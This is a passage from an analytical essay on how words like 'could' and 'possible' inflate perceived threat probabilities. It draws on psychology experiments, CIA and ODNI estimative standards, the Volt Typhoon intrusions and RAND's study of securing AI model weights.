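"Possible" causes similar trouble. In *How much will the sea level rise?* (2017), Juanchich and Sirota showed people a bar chart of projected rises by 2100 and asked them to complete the sentence "It is possible that the sea will rise ... inches". Participants then estimated the chance of the rise they had chosen. In the online version, 47 per cent of those who completed that sentence chose a rise from the extremes, found in at most 10 per cent of projections. Across all their choices, the chosen rise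 appeared in an average of 25 per cent of projections, but participants put its chance at an average of 58 per cent. When students repeated the task in a laboratory, 64 per cent chose an extreme, and the two averages were 16 and 49 per cent. So people who had just looked at the data gave chances two or three times too high. The usual summary, that people called a rise found in 10 per cent of projections "possible" and then gave it a 50 per cent chance, overstates the gap.

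Some participants may have meant "at least 12 inches" when they wrote "12 inches", which would make a higher figure correct. Juanchich and Sirota found that this reading fitted the estimates better for 39 per cent of participants in the online experiment on "possible". The "at least" reading probably explains only part of the gap.

Later experiments narrowed the finding. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023), 114 British participants chose both the probability word and the outcome. Only about 15 per cent of the predictions concerned an extreme. Most people picked the most common outcome and called it "likely" or "expected", and few used "possible". The preference for extremes therefore seems to depend on particular words. The overestimation was more general. The outcomes people chose occurred about 30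 per cent of the time, but they put the chance at 64 per cent.

In another of the 2023 experiments, participants read the frequencies off the graph quite accurately and still inflated the chances, so misreading the chart does not explain the error. Juanchich and colleagues suggest that people may have based their estimate on the word they had just written, giving an outcome they had called "likely" a number that fit the word. If so, somebody who writes "probably" in a draft may later remember the word but not the evidence. The 2023 experiments also have limits. The researchers had to discard more than a quarter of the sentences in the free-wording experiment as nonsensical, and the sentence frame ruled out "can" and "will", so the earlier result about those two words still stands.

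None of these experiments tested threat assessments. The participants were students and members of the public who answered questions about batteries, jeans and the sea. They mostly predicted quantities, whereas a theft either happens or doesn't. The closest parallel in a threat assessment is a date. "China could have the weights within six months" gives the fastest case in a range of possible times, much as "can last 3.5 hours" describes the longest-lasting battery, and a reader may well take six months as the expected time.

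### What officials make of the same words

The closest thing to a direct test is Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which appeared alongside Kent's essay in the CIA's journal. Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon what percentage they attached to various expressions. The most common answer for "will" was 100, and 91 per cent of each group answered within ten points of that. The most common answer for "could" was 50 in both groups, but only 60 per cent of the analysts and 56 per cent of the policy officers answered within ten points of that, below the 70 per cent Wark required for a consensus.

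These officials did not read "could" as "will", but many read it as an even chance, which is far more than a report of an ability alone can support. Some of them may have meant that the likelihood was unknown, because Wark recorded the midpoint when someone marked a range of percentages. An officer who thought "could" covered everything from 10 to 90 per cent would appear in the results as a 50.

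Policy officers also consistently gave lower figures than analysts. Kent had encountered the same tendency in 1951, after an estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". The chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Readers do not always err upwards, then, and experienced readers of intelligence may have learned to discount warnings.

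Analysts in the survey agreed no more closely on language about intent. The most common answer for "apparently is intent" was 60 per cent, but only half the analysts came within ten points of it. Another item quoted a sentence saying, in effect, that North Korea respected American power and was not expected to change this attitude. Wark asked how likely the sentence made it that North Korea would continue its provocations. The sentence contains no forecast of provocations, and Wark conceded that the question was a non-sequitur. Analysts who answered anyway gave figures from about 5 to 95 per cent. They had treated a remark about an attitude as a forecast of conduct, with some judging provocations likely and others unlikely. The survey was informal, and Wark worried that colleagues might have compared answers, but nothing in the questionnaires suggested that they had.

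Much larger studies have now tested the calibration of officials' own probability estimates, meaning how closely the chances they give match how often they are right. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by almost 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. He found them "overwhelmingly overconfident" and especially prone to false positives, meaning that they tended to accept false statements as true.

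Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) explains how Friedman detected the second bias. In some surveys, half the participants estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. Ties aside, the two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. If officials lean towards whichever statement they are shown, the total will be higher. The same bias would affect an official who is asked "what are the chances that China will steal this model?" and never "what are the chances that it won't?"

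Friedman did not test how officials read "could", and the question about ISIS concerns the historical record rather than a government's plans. But according to Dartmouth, he found similar overconfidence among undergraduates, master's students and people who work in finance. That makes it slightly more plausible that the experiments on batteries would have similar results with officials, though people can share one bias and not another. Two minutes of training, in which officials saw data on how overconfident people tend to be, significantly improved their estimates.

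### Fixed words for fixed odds

After the Yugoslav estimate, Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that matched five expressions to five ranges of odds. They left "possible" off the scale and reserved it, along with synonyms such as "could", "may" and "might", for something important that was neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the estimator could not judge. Estimators were never to add a modifier to these words, which ruled out "serious possibility" and "could well".

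A few offices pasted the chart on their walls. Other officials laughed at it, and a group whom Kent called the "poets" accused him of giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers were poets too and would miss his distinctions however carefully he drew them. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his colleagues.

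The idea returned after the intelligence failures over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Iraq's supposed weapons. The National Intelligence University notes that the October 2002 estimate on Iraq contained unexplained statements of confidence. In 2004 Congress required checks on whether intelligence products expressed uncertainty properly, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, issued a later version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), that sets out seven bands of likelihood. The table compares some common words.

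| Expression | Kent's chart | Commonest answer from Wark's analysts (share within ten points) | ODNI's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Not listed | 100% (91%) | Not listed |
| Almost certainly | 87–99% | 90% (99%) | 95–99% |
| Probably | 63–87% | 75% (90%) | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20% (80%) | 20–45% |
| May | No odds | 50% (73%) | Not listed |
| Could | No odds | 50% (60%) | Not listed |

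The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning. It forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule is sensible for this subject because analysts may have high confidence in what they know about a hacking team, and a hurried reader could easily mistake "high confidence" for a high chance of theft.

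But the fixed terms apply only to statements of likelihood, and "could" can always be defended as a statement of ability. An analyst can therefore write that China could steal a model without saying how likely that is, and readers will assume a likelihood themselves.

Writers have reasons to prefer "could" to a word tied to a numerical probability. If an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a theft, the correct term is "unlikely", but Kent saw that this sounds more dismissive than the writer intends when the event would be serious. "Could" also fits a 30 per cent chance, and it sounds like a warning. It is safer for the writer too, who can claim to have warned of the theft if it happens and is hard to blame if it doesn't.

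It is also unclear how closely analysts follow the directive. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. This is one person's memory in an opinion piece, but it fits Kent's experience. The piece proposes replacing the seven probability bands with four, one of which would define "possible" as 30 to 50 per cent. Analysts might find four bands easier to use, but they would lose "possible" as the word Kent had reserved for cases in which they could not give odds.

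Printing a number beside the word helps somewhat. In the online sea-level experiment, Juanchich and Sirota added "probability between 33% and 66%" after "possible" for some participants. The share who chose an extreme fell from 47 per cent to 3 per cent, and the average overestimate fell from 32 percentage points to 18. In the laboratory, fewer people chose extremes, but the overestimate did not shrink.

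### How a forecast loses its conditions

A clearly worded forecast can also mislead if someone drops its conditions. Analysts attach conditions when they cannot judge whether those conditions will hold. Kent complained that his customers would not accept "it is impossible to estimate" and would threaten to take the question to people who knew less. His office would give in and write that something would probably continue "but only if" two or three conditions held, though it could not estimate the odds of any of them.

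Kent's colleagues once had to produce tables showing how a country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. Fearing that somebody would separate the tables from the written caveats, they printed a warning across them in red. The warning shows that they expected such conditions to be dropped, but not how often this happens. Directive 203 requires analysts to state the assumptions an argument depends on and explain what follows if they are wrong, but it does not bind a minister's assistant or a journalist.

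What the loss does to a forecast is simple arithmetic. Take an invented sentence from an intelligence report: "If Beijing orders the theft of this model and a service makes the attempt, it could probably copy the weights within two years, given current defences." Suppose the analysts put the chance of an order at 30 per cent, the chance of an attempt after an order at 50 per cent, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 70 per cent. Their forecast of a theft is then

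0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105

or roughly 10 per cent. In the directive's vocabulary that is "very unlikely". The analysts never wrote it down, because their sentence covers only the last of the three factors.

An official then condenses the report for a minister: "China could probably copy the model's weights within two years." To save space, the official has left out whether China would order and attempt the theft, and the state of the defences. The sentence is still defensible as a description of Chinese capability. But the minister wanted to know whether the theft would happen, and reads "probably" as the answer. The minister infers a chance of something like 70 per cent, nearly seven times the analysts' figure.

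A newspaper obtains the summary and prints "China will steal top US AI model within two years, officials warn". The officials in Wark's study read "will" as 100 per cent. The headline writer may have wanted a stronger verb, which readers prefer. When Juanchich and colleagues asked people who had not seen the data to rank four statements about a battery, about half ranked the "will" statement first for interest and usefulness. "Possible" generally came third, and "unlikely" came last.

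Nobody learned anything new about Beijing's plans at any stage. The minister may even take the headline as independent confirmation of the summary, although both came from the same sentence about what would happen if somebody gave the order.

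## What cyber operations reveal about a state's intent

Analysts should be able to learn more about a state's intent from an intrusion than from a capability nobody has used, because somebody chose the target, made the effort to get in and accepted the risk of discovery. But it is often unclear who ordered the intrusion or what they wanted the access for. Cyber analysts also lack a reliable count of weapons, which was the best evidence their Cold War predecessors had.

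### Weapons that nobody can count

In *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), Herbert Lin, then chief scientist of the computing board at the US National Research Council, explained why such a count is impossible. Lin points out that an analyst who has never seen an adversary's new tank can still roughly estimate what it can do, because no tank will cross rough ground at 100 miles an hour. Software has no such limits, so an analyst has to obtain a copy of a hostile program and take it apart to find out what it does.

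Lin's example is the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine in January 2003. It infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, faster than any worm before it. But its code for picking random targets was faulty and skipped many addresses. Without the fault the worm would have done far more damage, and only people who had read the code could know that. A programmer can also fix such a fault much faster than a factory can improve a tank.

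Counting programs would not help, because they are easy to copy and a thousand copies make a state no stronger than one. A program written to break one particular plant may be useless against any other. Lin thinks the skill of a state's best hackers matters far more than the number it has trained, and it is unclear whom to count. He cites a report of "patriotic hackers" in China who may act in their country's interest without close coordination with its government. A cyber unit can practise on its own network, out of sight of the satellites that can watch an army on exercise. If Americans catch a technique in use, they will probably block it, so Lin expects an adversary to fight a real war with techniques nobody has seen before.

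He recalls President Lyndon Johnson saying in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about enemy missiles to be "way off". Satellite photographs cannot correct guesses about software in the same way.

This kind of ignorance leads analysts to overestimate the adversary. They know their own country's defences fairly well, so they assume those defences will perform about average. They know little about the adversary's weapons, so they assume it has every weapon it could have, that each works as well as it could, and that its operators never make mistakes. Lin observes that if the two sides are evenly matched, this method will always show the adversary winning.

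An analyst who compares attackers at their best with defenders at their average will overrate the attackers. Suppose both sides average 100 points, and each side's score can vary by up to 30 points either way on a given day. The attackers should win about half the time, but an analyst who gives them 130 and the defenders 100 will conclude that the attackers always win. He would conclude the same if the attackers averaged only 80, because their best score would still be 110. In the chain of probabilities, this is an error in r, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Analysts of cyber operations therefore often have poor evidence of capability as well as of intent.

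### One intrusion and five explanations

Lin then imagines that American investigators have traced an intrusion to computers in a country he calls Zendia. He lists five explanations that the technical evidence may be unable to tell apart:

- Zendia's leaders approved the operation and government agents carried it out.
- Junior officials carried it out without the leaders' approval, or even their knowledge.
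- Private citizens who resent the United States did it, and the government made no move to stop them.
- Outsiders, perhaps even Americans, had taken over the Zendian computers, and Zendia had nothing to do with it.
- The government wanted it done and got somebody else to do it, such as the local branch of a criminal gang.

Zendia's leaders intended the operation in only the first and last of the five cases. An analyst with no reason to think any case more likely than another should therefore put the chance that they ordered it at two in five. Writing "Zendia attacked us" would present that chance as a certainty.

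Other evidence can narrow the list. An agent inside the Zendian government may report the order, the code may resemble that of an earlier operation, or the intrusion may coincide with a diplomatic threat. Lin says the conclusion is still a judgement. He quotes a former Justice Department official who had watched colleagues announce the source, intent and scope of an attack and get all three wrong, and who said "they were often wrong, but never in doubt". American agencies have since become much more willing to name the state behind an intrusion, and prosecutors have indicted individual officers, so the question of who was responsible can be answered more often than in 2012. The purpose of an intrusion remains hard to determine even when everyone agrees on the culprit.

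Lin writes that analysts without direct evidence of purpose fall back on general principles. For example, the United States depends heavily on computers and its rivals cannot match its conventional forces, so it seems logical that they would attack its computers. Analysts may then quote the adversary's military writings that support this conclusion and dismiss the rest as propaganda. This reasoning would have led to the same conclusion about any rival in any year, so it can't help determine the purpose of a particular intrusion.

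Lin concedes that worst-case assessments of intent "may in fact be reflected in reality", although matching a perfect attacker against an average defender may mislead. He advises policymakers who think the worst outcomes are likely to shift some spending from keeping intruders out to recovering from the damage. The concession is correct, because showing that analysts have a motive to assume hostility does not show that the adversary is friendly. But that motive means that analysts' agreement with one another adds little evidence of hostility. To learn more, they need to find behaviour that would differ depending on the intruder's purpose.

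### Why a foothold can serve three purposes

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016), Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, explains why such behaviour is hard to find. He starts from the security dilemma, an older idea in the study of war, in which one state's steps to protect itself frighten another. Buchanan argues that a state that wants to be safe in cyberspace has reasons to break into other states' networks even if it plans no attack.

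A state that breaks into a foreign network may want to copy documents. It may also want to defend itself by watching foreign hackers at work. In one of Buchanan's examples, American operators broke into the systems Chinese hackers were using and learned whom they planned to attack next. Or the state may want to be able to disrupt the network in a future war. Operators can need months to learn how an unfamiliar system works, so a government that wants that option in wartime has to get in during peacetime.

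Spying and sabotage involve mostly the same work. The intruders find a flaw, get in, steal passwords, map the network and make sure they can return. Only the final step distinguishes a spy from a saboteur, and it may come years later or never. The purpose can also change in the meantime. An intelligence service that gained access for spying can be ordered to use it for sabotage, without another break-in for the victim to notice.

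The victim therefore has to consider all three purposes, and may respond by gaining footholds of its own, which will alarm the other side. In the older theory, states can reassure each other if weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. A stolen administrator's password doesn't meet that condition, because it looks the same whatever its purpose.

An analyst may correctly infer that a foothold is meant for sabotage, but that does not show that sabotage will follow. In 2016 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear talks failed and war broke out. American operators had placed implants in Iranian networks for this purpose. The talks succeeded and the Americans shelved the plan. An Iranian analyst who found the implants could have correctly concluded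 that Washington was preparing an attack and still been wrong to predict that it would happen.

### What American agencies inferred from Volt Typhoon

Buchanan's argument applies best to networks worth both spying on and disrupting, such as a defence ministry's. A small water company has fewer secrets, so spying is a less likely reason to break into its network. This difference was central to the American judgement of Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group backed by the Chinese state.

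In February 2024 CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, published *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. Their investigators had worked at organisations the group had broken into, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some were small and poorly defended but provided critical services to larger organisations or important places. Several were in American territories, including Guam, a Pacific island with major US military bases.

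The agencies describe a consistent method. The group first studied an organisation's network and staff, in some cases apparently closely enough to avoid using stolen passwords outside working hours. It entered through flaws in internet-facing devices, such as routers and firewalls. It then obtained an administrator's password and copied the database that holds the scrambled passwords of every account on the network, probably to unscramble them elsewhere. After that it did little except return to the same victims over several years to check and refresh its access. It probably copied one victim's password database from three servers over four years. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

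In some cases the group also looked for a way from the office computers to the operational technology, the machines that control pumps, valves and switches. The agencies saw the group try manufacturers' default passwords on such equipment. In one confirmed case it reached a control system and could have reached a second. Such access could have let it interfere with server room cooling or with energy and water controls.

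| What the agencies observed | Why a spy might do it | Why a saboteur might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful concealment | To keep a source | To keep access until a war |
| Fresh passwords over several years | To keep a source | To keep access until a war |
| Break-ins at small utilities | To reach a larger partner or learn about a military base | To cut off services |
| Little theft apart from passwords | Hard to explain over several years | The data are not the aim |
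| Default passwords tried on control equipment | To learn how the plant works | To be able to disrupt the plant |

The first two rows barely help to separate the explanations, since both kinds of intruder need to stay hidden and keep their access. The last two help more. It would be unusual for a spy to stay in a network for five years and take almost nothing, and spies seldom need to operate a pump. The lack of theft is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the group deleted logs and investigators may have missed some of what it took. The attempts on control equipment are the best evidence of the five, because investigators saw them happen and there are few other explanations for them.

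The agencies concluded that the group's targets and behaviour were "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage", and judged "with high confidence" that it was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical services. That confidence concerns the purpose of the access, not how likely an attack is. The agencies wrote only that they were "concerned about the potential" for the group to use the access for disruption if tensions or a military conflict arose.

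Canada's cyber agency, which joined in the warning, judged that the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure. The hackers are just as skilled when they target Canada, so the agency was presumably judging that Beijing has less reason to disrupt it. The agency treated separately the risk that damage in the United States would spread to Canada through shared systems.

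### Other readings of the same group

Microsoft had been more cautious when it first exposed the group in May 2023. It assessed with only "moderate confidence" that the campaign was developing capabilities that could disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. It wrote that the group's behaviour suggested the hackers meant "to perform espionage and maintain access" undetected for as long as possible. Microsoft also described them collecting data and packing it into archives to take away, although much of it was passwords.

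News coverage did not always preserve Microsoft's caution about Volt Typhoon. Microsoft had described a possible future capability, but *Fortune* ran an Associated Press story by Bajak (2023) under a headline that treated it as a current aim. The headline began *China-backed hacker group called 'Volt Typhoon' has been working to cripple American infrastructure*. In his first sentence, Bajak himself wrote only that the hackers "could be laying the technical groundwork" for potential disruption.

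Microsoft and the agencies probably reached different conclusions more because of their evidence than their reasoning. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see other parts of the group's activity. The agencies published nine months later, after more work inside victims' networks, and reported attempts on control equipment that Microsoft's account does not mention. An analyst with only the 2023 evidence could reasonably have judged espionage the more likely aim, then changed his mind in 2024.

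Ferren, Segal and Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accept that the access is for more than spying. They write in *The Cyber Gap* (September 2026) that China wants to "gain leverage in peacetime and wreak havoc during a conflict". China could gain that leverage without attacking, because the fear of an attack may make Washington more cautious. The group's efforts to stay hidden do not fit this peacetime aim very well, since a threat that nobody knows about puts no pressure on anyone. But Washington has known about the footholds since 2023 at the latest, and access that China first gained for wartime use may have become useful for leverage once the Americans found it.

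The Chinese government denies that Volt Typhoon works for it. In 2024 China's computer virus response centre described the group as a ransomware gang and accused American agencies of inventing its link to Beijing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025, however, that Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning. If they understood correctly, the remarks are the closest thing on the public record to a Chinese statement of intent. They support the view that the intrusions were meant to give China leverage, though officials may try to exploit an operation once it has been exposed, whatever its original purpose.

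Recent findings about Volt Typhoon complicate the picture. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, has notified hundreds of victims since it first identified the group's new network. The group builds chains of hijacked routers and other devices to disguise where its connections come from. It can assemble a chain in under two minutes, uses it for about four hours on average, and then takes it apart. It began relying more on these chains after American authorities disrupted an earlier network in early 2024. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

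Somebody in China evidently still wants this access enough to rebuild the means to it after losing them. That is good evidence of a lasting order, but weaker evidence of the order's purpose. The victims include water, rail, energy and emergency services, but also universities, defence contractors, government bodies and IT firms, which any spy would want to enter. The researchers infer from the pattern of targets a "sustained focus" on networks of lasting strategic value, which would interest both spies and saboteurs. The group may well be both spying and preparing for sabotage, but the case for pre-positioning still rests mainly on what the American agencies saw the hackers do near control equipment.

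### The condition in the annual threat assessments

American officials have usually attached a condition to their warnings about these footholds. ODNI's Annual Threat Assessments for 2023 and 2024 judged that Beijing would consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure if it thought a major conflict with the United States was imminent. The word "consider" adds a second condition, because Beijing could consider an attack and decide against it. The agencies' February 2024 advisory used similar wording, "in the event of a major crisis or conflict". A Transportation Security Administration notice (TSA, 2024) repeated the condition and described a "strategic shift" in Chinese activity from espionage towards pre-positioning. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes the 2025 assessment as describing access held "for attacks during crisis or conflict".

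The condition matters because it divides the forecast into parts that depend on different evidence. Let c be the chance of a major conflict within some period, a the chance of a serious cyber attack if there is one, and b the chance of such an attack if there isn't. Then

P(attack) = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Suppose, using invented figures, that c is 3 per cent, a is 60 per cent and b is 0.1 per cent. The chance of an attack is then just under 2 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the first term. Volt Typhoon's footholds in water companies are a reason to raise a, but they are very weak evidence about c, which depends on Taiwan, on the leaders in Beijing and Washington, and on luck. In this example, someone who drops the condition and reports a as the forecast overstates the danger about thirtyfold.

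The 2026 assessment still includes the condition, but not in its section on cyber threats. In that section, ODNI (2026) writes that China and Russia are continuing research and pre-positioning "to advance their premier cyber attack capabilities for use against the U.S.", but does not say when they would use them. The condition appears several pages later, in the overview of China, where ODNI refers to cyber capabilities for espionage and for "strategic advantage in the event of a conflict".

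The section on Taiwan is more specific. If the United States intervened in a war over the island, ODNI writes, it "probably would face significant but recoverable disruptions" to its transport from Chinese cyber attacks. ODNI's scale puts "probably" at 55 to 80 per cent. This forecast is clearer than those of earlier years because it gives a target, a rough level of damage and a trigger. ODNI also assesses in this section that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification, which bears on how likely the trigger is. Together, the three passages support a high a and a fairly low near-term c, but a reader of the cyber section alone would learn only that China is preparing to attack.

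In her DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI (2026), Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told Congress that China, Russia and others were seeking access to collect intelligence and to "create options for future disruption". This wording is more careful than "for use against the U.S." and fits the evidence on Volt Typhoon better, because a state may never use an option it has created.

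Some critics wanted a stronger warning. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, rate the analysis of cyber threats highly overall but complain that the assessment hedges on "specific ongoing adversarial cyber operations". Emilio Iasiello, a former government cyber analyst, replied in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*. He answers the complaint that ODNI did not name Volt Typhoon, among others, by arguing that a public summary does not need the names of hacking groups and that the organisations at risk already get the details through other channels. He also notes that Russia has a record of destructive attacks and that nobody has tied China to any.

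Iasiello is right that a public assessment need not sound an alarm. But the critics have a point about the omission of Volt Typhoon, because the name would have led readers to detailed evidence they could judge for themselves. Repeating the condition in the cyber section would have helped even more, without revealing any secrets.

### How often capable states have attacked

States' behavior so far gives some evidence about b, the chance of an attack without a major conflict. Sean Kanuck, then the US national intelligence officer for cyber issues, argued that the most damaging attacks are among the least likely. According to AFCEA's *The Most Capable Cyber Attackers Are Less Likely to Attack*, an account of his conference talk, he reasoned that only powerful states can carry out such attacks, and that these states know that inflicting such damage on the United States would harm their own interests.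 In his view, they spy constantly but would try to bring the country down only in a major war or a conflict that threatened their regime. He thought that less capable states such as Iran might see more benefit in doing great harm.

The Iranian case in 2026 fits Kanuck's argument but doesn't confirm it. Iran is a weaker cyber power than China, as his argument requires, but it was also in the kind of conflict in which he expected even the strongest states to attack, so the case can't show whether weakness or conflict made the difference. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran at the end of February and killed its supreme leader. In March a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company in retaliation for American attacks. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) recounts that at least 12 American states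 reported attacks in July on the controllers that water utilities use, and that some utilities lost pressure. *The Telegraph* reported in August that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days.

Highly capable states have also attacked countries other than the United States. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. Russian hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in 2015. In both cases the attacker was much stronger than the victim. Kanuck's argument depends on what an attacker expects to suffer in return, so it is best read as a claim about attacks on powerful opponents, not as evidence that skill makes a state peaceful.

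Craig and Valeriano, in *How to Think About a State's Cyber Capabilities*, warn against judging a state's cyber capability by how often it conducts cyber operations. Russia has often used them against its neighbours, but some, such as flooding Estonian websites with junk traffic, required little skill. A more capable state may hold back because victims can study a tool after it is used and fix the vulnerability it exploited. China's restraint could therefore mean that it does not want to attack, or that it is saving its tools for a war.

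In a 2014 study, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found cyber conflict between only 20 of them, or about one pair in six. They counted some 110 incidents, most of them minor. The rivals had long histories of hostility, so they were the states that a worst-case analyst would most expect to use every means available. The data end in 2011, before most of the operations discussed here, and cover only incidents that became public. The counts are more reliable for serious attacks than for spying, because a blackout in a city is harder to hide than a theft of information.

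Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the secretary of defence, warned that a combination of attacks could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would destroy property and kill people. He cited evidence of capability and opportunity: intruders had gained access to the control systems of American infrastructure. No cyber attack on the United States has since caused destruction on that scale.

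Thirty-five years without such an attack lower the estimated chance of one, but not to zero. If something has not happened in n years, a simple rule puts its chance in the next year at 1/(n + 2), which here is 1 in 37, or a little under 3 per cent. This is only a starting point, because the rule uses nothing but the number of years. It also assumes that next year will resemble the past, and the United States did not fight a war with China or Russia in any of those years. The record is therefore evidence that b is small, but it contains almost no evidence about a, the chance of a serious attack once such a war has begun. Panetta's critics are right that the catastrophe has not come, but this does not refute an agency that expects it only in wartime.

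### Why espionage has a different base rate

States don't show this restraint when it comes to spying. Kanuck, who doubts that powerful states would attack, reportedly said that they "will—and do" conduct cyber espionage. ODNI thinks foreign hackers will "almost certainly" continue because of the intelligence they gain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* lists three American operations against Chinese hackers in three years. The authorities disabled a network of thousands of infected devices in 2024, removed malicious software from more than 4,000 computers in 2025, and in August 2026 seized platforms that hackers had used against targets including NASA and the Federal Reserve.

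States spy more often than they sabotage because spying has milder consequences. Lin points out that most nations spy on one another without going to war over it, and that espionage does not violate international law. A government that steals a document may face expulsions, indictments or sanctions, while one that blacks out a city may be bombed. Spying is also useful immediately, whereas sabotage in peacetime uses up access that would be more useful in a war.

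Lin complains that politicians, journalists and even victims call both espionage and sabotage "cyber attacks", which hides the difference between them. In 2007, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a "sophisticated cyber attack", but the incident was espionage, in which hackers had apparently stolen data about the laboratory's visitors. Somebody who counts such cases as attacks will greatly overestimate how often states commit sabotage. Somebody could also make the opposite mistake and assume that theft is rare because sabotage is.

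Copying the weights of an AI model would be espionage, so an AI company can take little reassurance from Kanuck's argument or the missing Pearl Harbor. But the chance of a particular theft cannot be inferred from the high rate of spying either. If an intelligence service broke into 200 organisations a year, chosen at random from 10,000, it would be certain to spy on somebody, but any one organisation would face a 2 per cent chance of a break-in. Services do not choose at random, and a company with a frontier model is a more attractive target than most, to a degree that depends on what the service has orders to collect.

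## What the warnings about stolen AI model weights say

People who warn that China will steal frontier models argue mostly from indirect evidence, such as the skill of Chinese hackers and the poor security of American laboratories, because intelligence services keep their orders secret. Some claim only that a certain kind of attacker could succeed, while others claim that thefts are already happening. Several rely on the same study of attackers and defences, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND.

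### What RAND asked its experts

RAND studied what an AI company would have to do to stop different kinds of thieves from copying its weights. Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, 12 security specialists from government and industry, and two experts on disloyal employees. With their help, the researchers divided hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the people, time and money behind them.

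| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person of limited skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists' attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Attacks by individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Attacks by criminal syndicates; also thefts by insiders, who have fewer resources but better access |
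| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state services |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The classes describe operations, so the same country can appear in more than one. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but it reserves OC5 for a "handful" of top priorities. A theft therefore belongs in OC5 only if a government has already decided that it matters more than almost anything else its hackers could do. Anyone who uses the OC5 scores to describe what China could do to a laboratory is assuming that the Chinese government has ordered the theft and is willing to spend up to a billion dollars on it.

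The researchers then listed 38 routes a thief might take, including exploiting out-of-date software, bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment and storming the building. They listed a route if somebody had used it successfully against a real target, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for secret cases.

Experts scored each route for each class of operation from 1 to 5, in steps of 20 percentage points. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. Bribery scores 1 for an amateur, 4 for a criminal syndicate and 5 for an OC5 operation. In RAND's full set of scores, 20 of the 38 routes get a 5 for OC5, and nine get a 5 for OC4. A military takeover of the site gets only a 2, even for OC5.

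An attack counts as a success in these scores if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if he needs other attacks to obtain them, so the scores are not the chances of losing the weights. They also assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, not a laboratory that has prepared for spies. If a theft required three independent steps, each with an 85 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). A thief who could try another route after a failure would succeed more often.

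The scores account for willingness only in a narrow sense. Experts had to consider whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk of a particular route "when necessary to steal model weights", which assumes that the attacker wants to steal them. A service that badly wants the weights may still refuse to send gunmen into a data centre. In the chain of probabilities, the scores therefore help to estimate r, the chance that an attempt succeeds. They contain no estimate of p, the chance of an order, or q, the chance of an attempt. RAND also printed the questions from its first interviews, which cover routes of attack, defences and priorities, but not who is likely to try.

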